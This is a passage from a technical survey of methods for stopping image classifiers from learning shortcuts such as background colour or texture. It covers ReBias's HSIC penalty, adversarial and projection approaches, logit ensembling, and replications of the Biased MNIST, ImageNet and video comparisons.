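| Logit correction (2022) | ResNet-50 | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| uLA (2023) | self-supervised | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| PPA (2025) | CLIP ResNet-50 | 84.3 | 91.1 |
| PPA (2025) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| GERNE (2025), cue labels for validation | ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| GERNE (2025), no cue labels | ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 74.2 |
| D2CP (2026) | ViT-B/16 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
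| CHORD (2026) | ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 89.1 |
| CHORD (2026) | ViT-B/16 | 89.4 | 87.4 |

The highest scores are now 93.1% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, 2.6 and 3.7 points above logit correction. It is hard to say how much of this progress comes from better methods, because the choice of network alone has a large effect. On Waterbirds, plain training scores 7.9% with a linear classifier on CLIP's ResNet-50 features and 79.0% with the ViT-B/16 that Li and colleagues used. Even for an ordinary ResNet-50, Liu and colleagues report 62.9% for plain training and Li and colleagues report 72.6%.

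The two methods also train their final classifiers on different data. CHORD retrains its last layer on the validation images, without using their cue labels, while logit correction trains on the biased training images. Asaad and colleagues note that the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds within each class, so the shortcut is largely absent from the data CHORD uses at this stage. On CelebA, where the validation set keeps the correlation, CHORD's advantage with the same type of network is only one point.

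Cue labels in the validation data can matter as much as the training method. Without them for choosing settings, GERNE's accuracy drops by 12 points on CelebA but hardly changes on Waterbirds. Asaad and colleagues attribute the difference to the same imbalance in the CelebA validation set, which favours settings that suit the common groups. PPA and D2CP need cue labels in the validation data because they select the final model by worst-group accuracy, while CHORD keeps the last version.

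These differences are often hard to see in published tables. Zhao and colleagues list PPA at 87.2% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA, but the first score comes from a ViT-L/14 model and the second from a ResNet-50 model. Li and colleagues mark uLA as using cue labels for validation, although Tsirigotis and colleagues designed it to work without them.

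## Penalising features that carry the shortcut

ReBias, by Bahng and colleagues, penalises statistical dependence between the main model's features and the shortcut model's, without adjusting the main model's logits. Other methods train an adversary to detect the cue in the features, or use projection to remove it.

### Measuring dependence with kernels

Covariance is too weak a measure of dependence for this purpose because it can miss nonlinear relationships. Suppose z is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and w = z². Then z determines w completely, but their covariance is 0. The covariance between z² and w is 2/9, so transforming z reveals the dependence. *Beyond Trees* (2018) gives the general rule that two variables are independent if every bounded continuous function of one has zero covariance with every such function of the other, and uses it to discard unrelated pairs of variables.

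The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton, Bousquet and colleagues (2005), in *Measuring statistical dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt norms*, introduced, covers a very large set of such functions at once by using kernels. A kernel k(u, v) measures the similarity of u and v as an inner product between transformed versions of them. Bahng and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel,

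k(u, v) = exp(−‖u − v‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart. With this kernel, HSIC is zero exactly when the two sets of features are independent. A linear kernel would detect only second-order dependence, as *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation* (2007) points out.

Estimating HSIC from m examples takes four steps:

1. Fill an m × m matrix K with the similarities between the main model's features for every pair of examples.
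2. Fill a second matrix L in the same way from the shortcut model's features.
3. Centre each matrix by subtracting its row and column averages from every entry and adding back the overall average.
4. Multiply the centred matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by (m − 1)².

*Self-Supervised Learning with Kernel Dependence Maximization* (2021) writes this estimator as

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (m − 1)²,

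where the matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/m does the centring and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries.

Consider an example with four images: a red 3, a red 7, a blue 3 and a blue 7. We use a simple kernel that equals 1 if a model gives two images the same features and 0 otherwise. The shortcut model groups the images by colour, so after centring, its kernel matrix contains +1/2 for each pair of the same colour and −1/2 for each pair of different colours.

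If the main model also groups by colour, the two centred matrices are identical. All 16 products are +1/4, their sum is 4, and HSIC is 4/9. If the main model groups by digit instead, eight products are +1/4 and eight are −1/4, so HSIC is 0. Adding HSIC to the loss therefore favours the model that groups by digit.

This estimator is slightly too high on average. If a main model sorted the four images into two pairs at random, it would match the colour grouping one time in three. The average estimate would be 4/27, or about 0.15, even though the sorting is unrelated to colour. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, according to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024). Bahng and colleagues train with an unbiased estimator, which leaves out each example's similarity to itself and adjusts the other terms. For the three possible pairings it gives 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which average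 to zero.

### How ReBias trains the two networks

Let f be the main model, g the shortcut model, and L(f) and L(g) their cross-entropy losses. ReBias solves

min over f of { L(f) + λ × max over g of [ HSIC(f, g) − λ_g × L(g) ] }.

The inner maximisation searches for the shortcut model g whose features depend most on the main model's. The term L(g) also keeps g accurate on the training labels, so that it learns the cue. Because g processes only one pixel or a small patch at a time, it cannot reproduce main-model features that depend on a larger area.

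Training makes two updates on each batch of examples, each changing one model while the other stays fixed. The first changes the main model to reduce L(f) + λ × HSIC(f, g), and the second changes the shortcut model to reduce L(g) − λ_g × HSIC(f, g). Bahng and colleagues set both λ and λ_g to 1 in all their experiments.

The penalty applies to the features just before the classifier. Both networks compute maps of how strongly each feature responds at each position in the image. A pooling layer averages each map over all positions, and a linear classifier turns the averages into logits. HSIC compares the two networks' pooled averages. For videos, Bahng and colleagues applied it to the logits instead, because this made training more stable.

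HSIC also depends on the kernel width σ. If σ is very small, each image is similar only to itself, so K is nearly the identity matrix and HSIC hardly responds to changes in the features. If σ is very large, all images count as similar and HSIC is close to zero whatever the features are. Bahng and colleagues used a width of 1 for the digits and the median distance between features for photographs and videos.

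### What independence means for linear models

Bahng and colleagues prove what independence requires when both models are linear and the inputs follow a normal distribution. If f(x) = Ax + a and g(x) = Bx + b, and the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the two outputs is AΣBᵀ. Jointly normal variables are independent exactly when their covariance is zero, so the models are independent exactly when AΣBᵀ = 0. For models with one output each and weight vectors w and v, the condition is

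wᵀΣv = 0.

This means the weight vectors are orthogonal under the inner product defined by Σ, which is ordinary orthogonality when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In that case, if a shortcut model has weights (1, 0) and so uses only colour, an independent main model must have weights proportional to (0, 1) and so use only shape.

The penalty works less well when colour and shape are correlated, as they are in data with a shortcut. Suppose both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A main model that uses only shape then has a covariance of 0.9 with the shortcut model, so the penalty discourages it. The independent model has weights on colour and shape proportional to (−0.9, 1), so it subtracts most of the colour signal from the shape signal. On shifted data, where colour and shape are unrelated, colour still influences its output, but in the opposite direction.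 Logit ensembling overcorrects in a similar way when the shortcut model is overconfident.

For non-linear networks, Bahng and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a theory of which pairs of models are independent, so they offer an argument about pairs of inputs instead. The main model can lower HSIC by moving apart its features for two images that the shortcut model represents as more similar than average, or by bringing together its features for two images that the shortcut model separates. When colour is the shortcut, the penalty thus encourages the main model to distinguish a red 3 from a red 7 and to treat a red 3 and a blue 3 alike.

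### The conflict between independence and accuracy

In the four images above, each digit appears once in each colour. If the batch instead contains two red 3s and two blue 7s, the label matches the shortcut model's grouping. A main model that groups these images by digit also groups them by colour, so its HSIC is 4/9 even if it ignores colour.

| Main model's features | HSIC | Best possible accuracy |
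|---|---|---|
| One value for both 3s, another for both 7s | 4/9 | 100% |
| One value for the first 3 and first 7, another for the rest | 0 | 50% |
| A different value for each image | 2/9 | 100% |

The second row has the lowest penalty but cannot separate the classes. Its cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69, while the first row can bring cross-entropy close to zero. If the features can take only two values, the first row has the lower total loss when λ × 4/9 is less than 0.69, or λ is below about 1.6. With a larger λ, training would favour the useless features.

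In the third row, the penalty is halved with no loss of accuracy, because the features distinguish images that the shortcut model treats as identical. A main model could do this by representing details of the handwriting, which may help it recognise digits in other colours, or by memorising the images, which would not help.

The conflict arises with any kernel. If the main model's features are independent of the colour features, so is any prediction computed from them. With ten equally common colours, an independent prediction matches the digit that the colour indicates only 10% of the time. If 99.7% of the images are aligned, the prediction can therefore be correct on at most 10.3% of the training data. This limit adds the 10% where the prediction agrees with the colour to the 0.3% where the colour is wrong. ReBias still scores 100% in-distribution on such digits, so its features cannot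 be fully independent of the colour. The penalty pushes the features away from the shortcut model's, and λ controls how much accuracy the main model loses in exchange.

A penalty avoids this conflict if it compares average features only within each label, as BiasFlow (Deng and colleagues, 2026) does. A network that uses only shape can give red 3s and blue 3s the same average features and still separate 3s from 7s. However, the method needs some blue 3s as well as cue labels. In the batch of red 3s and blue 7s, it would have no pair of averages to compare.

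### Training an adversary on the features

Another way to remove a cue is to train a small classifier, the adversary, to detect it in the main model's features, and to change the features so that the adversary fails. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer, which makes it convenient to do both at once. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no trained parameters. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder.

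For example, suppose the adversary multiplies a feature h by 2 to get its logit for "red". If h = 1 on a red image, the adversary gives red a probability of 0.88, and the gradient of its loss with respect to h is −0.24. An ordinary update would increase h and make the colour easier to detect. With λ = 1, the encoder receives +0.24 instead and decreases h. The adversary's weights still receive the ordinary gradient, so it keeps getting better at detecting whatever red remains in the features.

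Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, derive a version of this method from mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the cue. If b is the cue, F the features and H entropy, the mutual information is

I(b; F) = H(b) − H(b | F).

Training cannot change H(b), which depends only on how common each cue value is, so it must increase H(b | F), the uncertainty about the cue that remains once the features are known. Computing this exactly would require the true probability of each colour given the features, so Kim and colleagues train an adversary to estimate that probability. They train the encoder to predict the label, to make the adversary's prediction as uncertain as possible, and to increase the adversary's loss through gradient reversal.

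The uncertainty term addresses a weakness of reversal alone, because high entropy rules out confident mistakes. An adversary that always confuses red with blue has a very high loss, but the features it reads still reveal the colour, since swapping its two answers would correct them.

Kim and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. Accuracy was 75.0% with plain training, 83.6% with gradient reversal alone and 90.3% with the full method. The gain was smaller for faces. They trained a network to recognise gender from pictures of women under 30 and men aged 40 or over, then tested it on older women and younger men. Removing age from the features raised accuracy from 59.9% to 68.0%. Guessing would give 50%. They suggest that age and gender are not completely independent, so removing one also removes some information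 about the other.

The method did less well when other researchers tested it. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) found that it scored about one point below plain training on CelebA and on seven-cue Biased MNIST, and 16 points below on visual question answering. The CelebA and visual question answering results come from single runs, so the one-point gap on CelebA could easily be chance, but the 16-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

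### Adversaries that predict the label

If nobody has labelled the cue, an adversary can be trained to predict the task label from a part of the input that should not be enough to determine it. *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) attaches such an adversary to the question encoder of a visual question answering model. The adversary predicts the answer from the encoded question alone, and its reversed gradient trains the encoder to make the encoding less useful for that prediction.

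As Cadene and colleagues point out, this gradient reaches only the question encoder, while RUBi's mask affects the whole main model.

A strong adversarial penalty can remove information that the task needs. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues made the penalty too large, the question encoding lost even the information that a "What color" question requires a colour as its answer. They therefore added a second term that rewards the model for becoming more certain after it sees the picture. Suppose the question alone leaves yellow and green equally likely, with an entropy of 0.693, and the picture changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, with an entropy of 0.325. The reward is the difference, 0.368. This term updates only the question encoder, because the other parts of the model could increase the reward by making all their predictions more confident.

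Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, applied the same idea to SNLI sentence pairs. A model that reads only the hypothesis gets 69% of these pairs right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. Their adversary predicts the label from the encoded hypothesis alone. The adversary did poorly by the end of training, and the main model's test accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. But a new classifier trained on hypotheses from the frozen encoder performed almost as well as an ordinary hypothesis-only model. An adversary's failure during training is therefore weak evidence that the features no longer contain the cue.

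Belinkov and colleagues also tried an approach without a separate adversary. They replaced some premises with random ones and reversed the gradient to the hypothesis encoder on those pairs. This penalised the model for predicting the original label without a relevant premise. The new classifier recovered less of the cue, but the main model's test accuracy fell to 78.3%. One problem is that the original label can still be right, since two unrelated sentences may well be neutral.

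Training against an adversary can be unstable because the encoder receives opposing gradients from the two classifiers. Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, measured noisy gradients early in training, and many runs with a large penalty failed. They got a more stable result on the second version of VQA-CP by training for 2,000 steps without gradient reversal, then gradually increasing its strength over 4,000 steps. The delay did not help on the first version, where the language cue is stronger and the plain model overfits about twice as fast. The penalty also lowered in-distribution accuracy by about 19 points on the first version and 11 on the second.

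### Projecting the cue out

HEX, which Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, introduced, removes a cue by linear regression. Its target is texture. One part of the network describes texture by counting how often each pair of grey levels occurs in neighbouring pixels, using a version of the count that training can adjust. Another part computes ordinary image features. A shared final layer then produces two sets of outputs for each batch: F_A from both parts together, and F_G from the texture part alone. HEX computes

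F_L = (I − F_G (F_Gᵀ F_G)⁻¹ F_Gᵀ) F_A,

and applies the loss to F_L. This is what remains of F_A after a linear regression on F_G. At test time, the network makes its predictions with the texture input set to zero.

For two striped 3s and two dotted 7s, texture alone might give outputs of (1, 1, −1, −1) for the class "3", and both parts together might give (3, 1, −1, −3). Subtracting the texture output once would leave (2, 0, 0, −2), which still correlates with texture. The regression coefficient is 8/4 = 2, so HEX subtracts the texture output twice and leaves (1, −1, 1, −1). This is positive for one 3 and one 7, so it no longer separates the classes. Like HSIC, HEX conflicts with accuracy when the label and the cue match throughout a batch.

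The texture descriptor is fairly precise. Wang and colleagues trained it on digits from four collections, then tested how well its features predicted the collection and the digit. At one learning rate, the features predicted the collection correctly 74% of the time and the digit 16% of the time, compared with 25% and 10% for guessing. Features from an ordinary one-layer network predicted the digit correctly 45% of the time. The descriptor still captures some of the digit's shape, and HEX slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary MNIST.

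On photographs of office objects, HEX improved accuracy only when the test pictures had clearly different backgrounds from the training pictures. It lowered accuracy in two tests where the backgrounds were similar, as expected if it discards background information. Wang and colleagues also report large fluctuations during training. The texture part can also learn something irrelevant, in which case the projection removes nothing useful and HEX behaves like plain training.

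D2CP, the 2026 method of Zhao and colleagues, still uses projection as one step but does not depend on a fixed texture descriptor.

### Differences from adjusting logits

The methods differ in what the user must provide:

| Method | What the user provides | What training changes directly |
|---|---|---|
| Logit ensembling | any model that predicts the label from the cue | the prediction inside the loss |
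| ReBias | a type of network that can capture only the cue | pooled features |
| Adversary that predicts the cue | cue labels, or a program that computes them | the encoder's features |
| Adversary that predicts the label | a part of the input that contains the cue | the features of that part |
| HEX | a descriptor of the cue | the outputs of the final layer |
| BiasFlow | cue labels | average features within each class |

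Logit ensembling is the most flexible in this respect. Clark and colleagues note that an adversary that predicts the label cannot be applied directly to cues such as word overlap, which depend on both sentences. Ensembling needs only a linear classifier with a few overlap features. Kim and colleagues needed no human labels for colour because a program could compute them from the pixels, but computing labels for texture would be much harder.

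Logit ensembling weakens the push towards the true class on aligned examples, while a feature penalty leaves it at full strength. With a feature penalty, the main model can therefore still learn from any good evidence in these examples, but it also keeps an incentive to learn the cue, which the penalty has to counteract.

A penalty such as HSIC can act even when a batch contains only aligned examples, which is common when conflicting examples are rare. If 0.3% of images are conflicting, about 46% of batches of 256 images contain none. Bahng and colleagues tested the extreme case on points in a plane, where one coordinate was the cue and matched the class in all the training data. Accuracy on points without this correlation was 55% with plain training and 89% with ReBias. With logit ensembling, the main model would have had no gradient to learn from if the shortcut model always predicted the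 correct class with full confidence. The researchers knew exactly which coordinate was the cue, which made the test easier.

Overconfident probabilities from the shortcut model are a serious problem for logit ensembling but matter less when the penalty compares features, though the user must then choose λ and the kernel width. Bahng and colleagues argue that ReBias trains stably because the penalty only supplements the ordinary loss, and they believe altering the logits prevented the other methods from converging on videos. But ReBias is sensitive to training details. Changing only the optimiser raised its average shifted accuracy on the coloured digits by six points.

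Clark and colleagues object that some cues are essential to the task, and this objection applies most strongly to methods that erase information. Grand and Belinkov found that their adversarially trained models often ignored important words in the question and relied too much on whatever stood out in the picture. Logit ensembling does not require the encoder to discard information about the question. It only reduces how much the model can lower its training loss by guessing from the question alone.

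## The direct comparison on coloured digits, ImageNet textures and action videos

Bahng and colleagues compared ReBias with logit ensembling and logit reweighting on three tasks. The shortcut was background colour in the digits, texture in the photographs, and scenery and objects in the action videos. Within each task, they used the same type of main network for every method and the same type of shortcut network for these three, with one-pixel windows for the digits, small patches for the photographs and single frames for the videos. They kept the batch size, learning rate and number of epochs the same for all methods and averaged three runs. Below, Learned-Mixin refers to Learned-Mixin+H, the version with the entropy penalty.

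### Coloured digits

The correlation in one-cue Biased MNIST is the probability that a training digit has its class's colour. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 60 have a conflicting colour at a correlation of 0.999 and about 600 at 0.990. In the shifted test, the colours are random. Every row of the table except the last gives shifted accuracy.

| Correlation | Plain training | HEX | Learned-Mixin | RUBi | ReBias |
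|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4 | 10.8 | 12.1 | 13.7 | 22.7 |
| 0.997 | 33.4 | 16.6 | 50.2 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| 0.995 | 72.1 | 19.7 | 78.2 | 90.4 | 76.0 |
| 0.990 | 89.1 | 24.7 | 88.3 | 93.6 | 88.1 |
| Average | 51.2 | 18.0 | 57.2 | 60.2 | 62.7 |
| Average in-distribution accuracy | 100 | 74.1 | 15.2 | 99.7 | 100 |

ReBias has the highest average, but only because of the results at the two strongest correlations. At 0.995, RUBi is 14 points ahead of ReBias, and at 0.990, ReBias is a point below plain training. RUBi would have had the highest average with a different choice of correlations.

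ReBias's largest gain over plain training, 31 points at 0.997, is also the least certain. The plain result has a standard error of 12.1 points, so its three runs must have differed widely. ReBias varied much less, with a standard error of 0.8 points.

HEX's low scores are weak evidence about projection in general, because its descriptor records patterns of grey levels and is therefore poorly suited to detecting a colour cue.

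### Learned-Mixin's errors on aligned digits

Learned-Mixin raises average shifted accuracy by six points, but its in-distribution accuracy falls to 15.2%. Both can happen because only a tenth of the images in the shifted test have their usual colour, so a network could get all of those wrong and still score 90% on that test.

Subtracting a tenth of the in-distribution accuracy from the shifted score and dividing the result by 0.9 gives an estimate of accuracy on conflicting digits alone. This works because in-distribution accuracy is nearly the same as accuracy on aligned digits.

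| Correlation | Learned-Mixin, in-distribution | Learned-Mixin, conflicting | RUBi, conflicting | ReBias, conflicting | Plain training, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.9 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.997 | 6.7 | 55 | 37 | 60 | 26 |
| 0.995 | 17.5 | 85 | 89 | 73 | 69 |
| 0.990 | 33.6 | 94 | 93 | 87 | 88 |

At 0.990, Learned-Mixin classifies conflicting digits slightly more accurately than any other method, but it misclassifies two thirds of the aligned ones. It has clearly learned digit shape and seems to avoid predicting whichever digit the colour indicates.

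Over-subtraction, in which the main model removes more of the shortcut than the data justifies, would produce this pattern. This explanation is inferred from the loss, and Bahng and colleagues did not test it. At a correlation of 0.990, a calibrated colour model favours the digit indicated by the colour over any other by about 900 to 1. A gate of 2 in Learned-Mixin would square those odds inside the loss. The best main model would then have to cancel the excess by treating the colour as evidence of about 900 to 1 against that digit. At a correlation of 0.999, the same gate would raise this to about 9,000 to 1, which fits the lower accuracy on aligned digits at stronger correlations. An overconfident shortcut model would have a similar effect even with a gate of 1.

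### Photographs and texture clusters

For the second task, Bahng and colleagues used 9-class ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with its photographs grouped into broad classes such as dog, bird and turtle. Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, for example recognising a swan by the water around it.

Nobody has labelled the textures in these photographs, so the researchers built a substitute:

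1. They passed each image through an early layer of VGG16, a network already trained on ImageNet, and recorded how strongly each pair of its features responded together. This record captures edges and colours but not the layout of the picture.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the images into nine groups with similar records.
3. They calculated accuracy separately for each combination of cluster and class that contained more than ten images.
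4. They averaged those accuracies, giving each combination the same weight.

Suppose a network correctly classifies 95% of the 400 bird pictures in one cluster and 70% of the 20 in another. Its ordinary accuracy on birds is 93.8%, but the average of its accuracies on the two clusters is 82.5%. Because the clustering depends on its random starting point, the researchers repeated it three times and averaged the scores.

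They also used two existing test sets. ImageNet-A contains web photographs that a standard ImageNet network misclassified, some of them because of a misleading background, such as a bee on a hummingbird feeder. ImageNet-C adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. For comparison, they also trained a network on the original photographs plus copies with altered textures.

| Method | In-distribution | Texture-balanced | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
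|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 54.2 |
| Shortcut model alone | 67.7 | 65.9 | 18.8 | 31.7 |
| Copies with altered textures | 88.4 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 61.1 |
| Learned-Mixin | 64.1 | 62.7 | 15.0 | 27.5 |
| RUBi | 90.5 | 88.6 | 27.7 | 53.7 |
| ReBias | 91.9 | 90.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 |

ReBias comes first on every test except ImageNet-C. It beats plain training by 1.7 points on the texture-balanced score, but that margin is no larger than its own standard error on that score. Its 4.7-point gain on ImageNet-A is more than twice the combined standard error, but those photographs are difficult for many reasons besides texture.

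The texture-balanced score is weak evidence about shortcuts. In every row it is 1.4 to 2.0 points below in-distribution accuracy, and both measures rank the methods in the same order. The clusters also may not isolate texture. Only four of the nine classes have more than 30% of their images in a single cluster. The researchers named the main cluster "Face" for dogs, cats and monkeys and "Eye" for birds. A classifier that uses a dog's face is not taking a shortcut, because the face is part of the dog.

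Bahng and colleagues also compared those four classes with the other five. Plain training scored 90.6% on the four and 86.3% on the rest, a difference they interpret as texture bias. ReBias scored 94.8% and 90.4%, so both figures rose by about four points and the gap did not shrink. ReBias seems to have improved the classifier generally without making it depend less on texture.

In the paper's table, Learned-Mixin's main model did worse than its own shortcut model on all four tests. (The table gives Learned-Mixin's in-distribution accuracy as 64.1%, but the text gives 67.9%.) A failure of precision could explain the poor results. The small-patch network classifies two thirds of the photographs correctly, so it must have learned a good deal about the objects themselves.

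### Videos of mime artists

The training videos for the third task came from Kinetics, a large collection of filmed actions. The shifted test used Mimetics, which contains recordings of mime artists without scenery or props. Bahng and colleagues used ten classes that occur in both, including driving a car, playing the piano and surfing.

| Method | Kinetics (in-distribution) | Mimetics (shifted) |
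|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 54.5 | 18.9 |
| Shortcut model alone | 50.7 | 18.4 |
| Learned-Mixin | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| RUBi | 22.4 | 13.4 |
| ReBias | 55.8 | 22.4 |

Random guessing would score 10%. Learned-Mixin scores close to that even in-distribution, so its main model learned almost nothing, and RUBi's learned little. Because these two versions did not train properly on videos, the experiment does not measure how well they remove a shortcut when trained properly.

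ReBias's 3.5-point gain on Mimetics is small, equal to about five videos. The full set has 713 videos in 50 classes, so the ten classes used would contain about 143 if they were of average size. In this task, ReBias applied its penalty to the logits, so the result is not evidence for penalising internal features.

### How fair the comparison was

Learned-Mixin and RUBi were both developed for language tasks, including visual question answering, so Bahng and colleagues had to adapt them to tasks with a single input. RUBi's mask, for example, originally depended on the question alone. In the new tasks, the main classifier and the shortcut network receive the same image, and only the shortcut network's architecture limits what it can use.

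The original methods also control what the shortcut model learns from its data, for instance by giving it only part of the input. Bahng and colleagues left this out because they wanted to compare the training objectives alone. The omission matters little for the digits, since a one-pixel network cannot detect shape, but it matters more for the photographs, because the small-patch network learned part of the task.

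They did keep each method's order of training. For Learned-Mixin, they first trained the shortcut model (5 epochs on the digits, 30 on the other tasks) and then froze it. For RUBi, they trained both networks together.

Using the same learning rate for every method can favour whichever method it happens to suit. Learned-Mixin is also sensitive to the weight of its entropy penalty, and an unsuitable weight could enlarge the gate and cause errors like those on the aligned digits.

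The study's released code may also differ from the original Learned-Mixin and RUBi methods. Chakraborty and Das (2021), who replicated the study in *RC2020 Report*, state that the study's version of Learned-Mixin does not use an ensemble. If they are right, the Learned-Mixin scores may be for a different method, and over-subtraction may not explain them. In their reconstruction of the code, the RUBi version adds a RUBi term to the main model's ordinary cross-entropy, whereas the original RUBi replaces that cross-entropy with the masked loss. Keeping the unmasked loss would restore some of the main model's incentive to use colour.

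### Repeating the digit experiment

Chakraborty and Das ran the released code for plain training, RUBi and ReBias, again averaging three runs. Later in 2021, Hong and Yang ran the same methods and Learned-Mixin as baselines for their own method in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*. Hong worked at Naver, as did several of the original researchers, so this rerun is less independent than Chakraborty and Das's.

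Each cell gives shifted accuracy in the original study, in Chakraborty and Das's replication and in Hong and Yang's rerun.

| Method | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 10.4 / 10.2 / 11.8 | 33.4 / 48.6 / 57.2 | 72.1 / 73.0 / 74.5 | 89.1 / 88.1 / 88.9 |
| Learned-Mixin | 12.1 / – / 10.5 | 50.2 / – / 56.0 | 78.2 / – / 80.9 | 88.3 / – / 91.5 |
| RUBi | 13.7 / 10.4 / 10.6 | 43.0 / 35.5 / 49.6 | 90.4 / 65.8 / 71.8 | 93.6 / 84.4 / 85.9 |
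| ReBias | 22.7 / 21.1 / 26.5 | 64.2 / 62.0 / 65.8 | 76.0 / 75.8 / 75.4 | 88.1 / 87.6 / 88.4 |

ReBias's scores held up well. In the replication, they are all within about two points of the original.

RUBi's original result did not replicate. At a correlation of 0.995, it scored 65.8% in Chakraborty and Das's replication and 71.8% in Hong and Yang's rerun, compared with 90.4% in the original, where the standard error was 0.4 points. Chakraborty and Das nevertheless describe their digit results as within 1% of the published ones. In both reruns, RUBi scored below plain training at all three weaker correlations, so the method probably did not cause its two wins in the original study. Nam and colleagues provide indirect support from a different set of coloured digits. When they put RUBi's mask into their own two-network method, shifted accuracy with 99.5% aligned examples was 36.4%, compared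 with 35.3% for plain training. As shown earlier, the mask's effect depends on where training places the logits, which may make it sensitive to implementation details.

ReBias's largest lead over plain training, at 0.997, also shrank in the reruns, from 31 points to 13 in the replication and 9 in Hong and Yang's rerun, because plain training did much better than in the original. At 0.995 the lead was three points or less in both reruns.

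In Hong and Yang's rerun, Learned-Mixin beat ReBias by 5.5 points when the correlation between colour and digit was 0.995, and by 3.1 points when it was 0.990. At weaker correlations it did worse than plain training, scoring 89.5% against 98.2% at 0.9. Aligned digits, whose colour is the one usually paired with them in training, make up a tenth of the test, so errors on them alone could account for that difference.

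Chakraborty and Das extended the experiment to weaker correlations, where ReBias gave no benefit:

| Correlation | Plain training | RUBi | ReBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| 0.95 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.5 |
| 0.90 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| 0.85 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |

A cue that is right 98% of the time is still a strong shortcut by most standards, but it leaves about 1,200 conflicting training images, enough for plain training to learn digit shape. Chakraborty and Das suspect the digits are too easy. A harder task might need many more conflicting examples before plain training caught up.

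### Repeating the ImageNet experiment

Chakraborty and Das could not train ReBias on the photographs. Their graphics card had too little memory for the original batch size of 128, so they used 16, and ReBias's gradients grew without limit after the first epoch. Changing the optimiser, learning rate and kernel widths did not help. Neither did accumulating gradients over eight batches before each update, which matches a batch of 128 for an ordinary loss. The original researchers replied that the penalty needs a large batch and that accumulating gradients cannot replace one.

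HSIC, the dependence measure in the penalty, compares pairs of images within a batch. Accumulating gradients over eight batches of 16 never compares images from different batches, so it covers only 960 pairs (120 per batch), while a single batch of 128 contains 8,128. Each small batch also gives a noisy estimate.

The replication provides little other evidence about ReBias's accuracy on photographs. Its shortcut model scored 79.9% on the ordinary validation images but 0% on the texture-balanced score, which uses the same images, so the evaluation almost certainly contained an error.

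Hong and Yang did train every method successfully. Their results give in-distribution accuracy, the texture-balanced score and ImageNet-A:

| Method | In-distribution | Texture-balanced | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 94.0 | 92.7 | 30.5 |
| Learned-Mixin | 79.2 | 76.6 | 19.0 |
| RUBi | 93.9 | 92.5 | 31.0 |
| ReBias | 94.0 | 92.7 | 30.5 |
| SoftCon | 95.3 | 94.1 | 34.1 |

ReBias and plain training have identical scores on all three tests. ReBias did about as well as in the original study or better, but plain training improved by more. In the original study's appendix, Bahng and colleagues report a separate set of runs in which ReBias reached 92.6% on the texture-balanced score, two points more than in their main table, with the same optimiser, Adam. Scores can therefore differ between training runs by more than the 1.7-point gain they attributed to the penalty.

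### Copied scores

Several later works reprint the original figures instead of running the rival methods again, so a ranking that appears in several places may come from a single experiment. The digit scores that *EnD* (Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto, 2021) lists for HEX, Learned-Mixin, RUBi and ReBias exactly match those in Bahng and colleagues' table. *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) cites the same table as the source of its comparison. Its best method scores 90.6% at a correlation of 0.995, close to the reprinted 90.4% for RUBi but about 25 points above RUBi's score in the replication and 19 points above its score in Hong and Yang's rerun. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also presents the digit and video results as published.

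Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *SelecMix*, report far better results for ReBias on another set of coloured digits. With 0.5% conflicting examples, it scored 71.4%, against 35.7% for plain training and 63.9% for Nam and colleagues' example weighting. In one-cue Biased MNIST, the same share of conflicting examples gave ReBias a lead of only one to four points. On small photographs where the cue was the type of image corruption, ReBias scored 22.1% and plain training 23.3%. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the dataset and on how well the chosen shortcut network fits the cue.

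### Contrastive penalties with the same shortcut model

SoftCon, Hong and Yang's method for data without colour labels, also uses a one-pixel network as its shortcut model, but more effectively. Its contrastive loss pulls together the features of images of the same digit and pushes other pairs apart. The pull is strongest on same-digit pairs that the shortcut model places far apart, so the loss pulls a red 3 strongly towards a blue 3 but barely towards another red 3. SoftCon adds this loss to ordinary cross-entropy and samples rare combinations of digit and colour more often.

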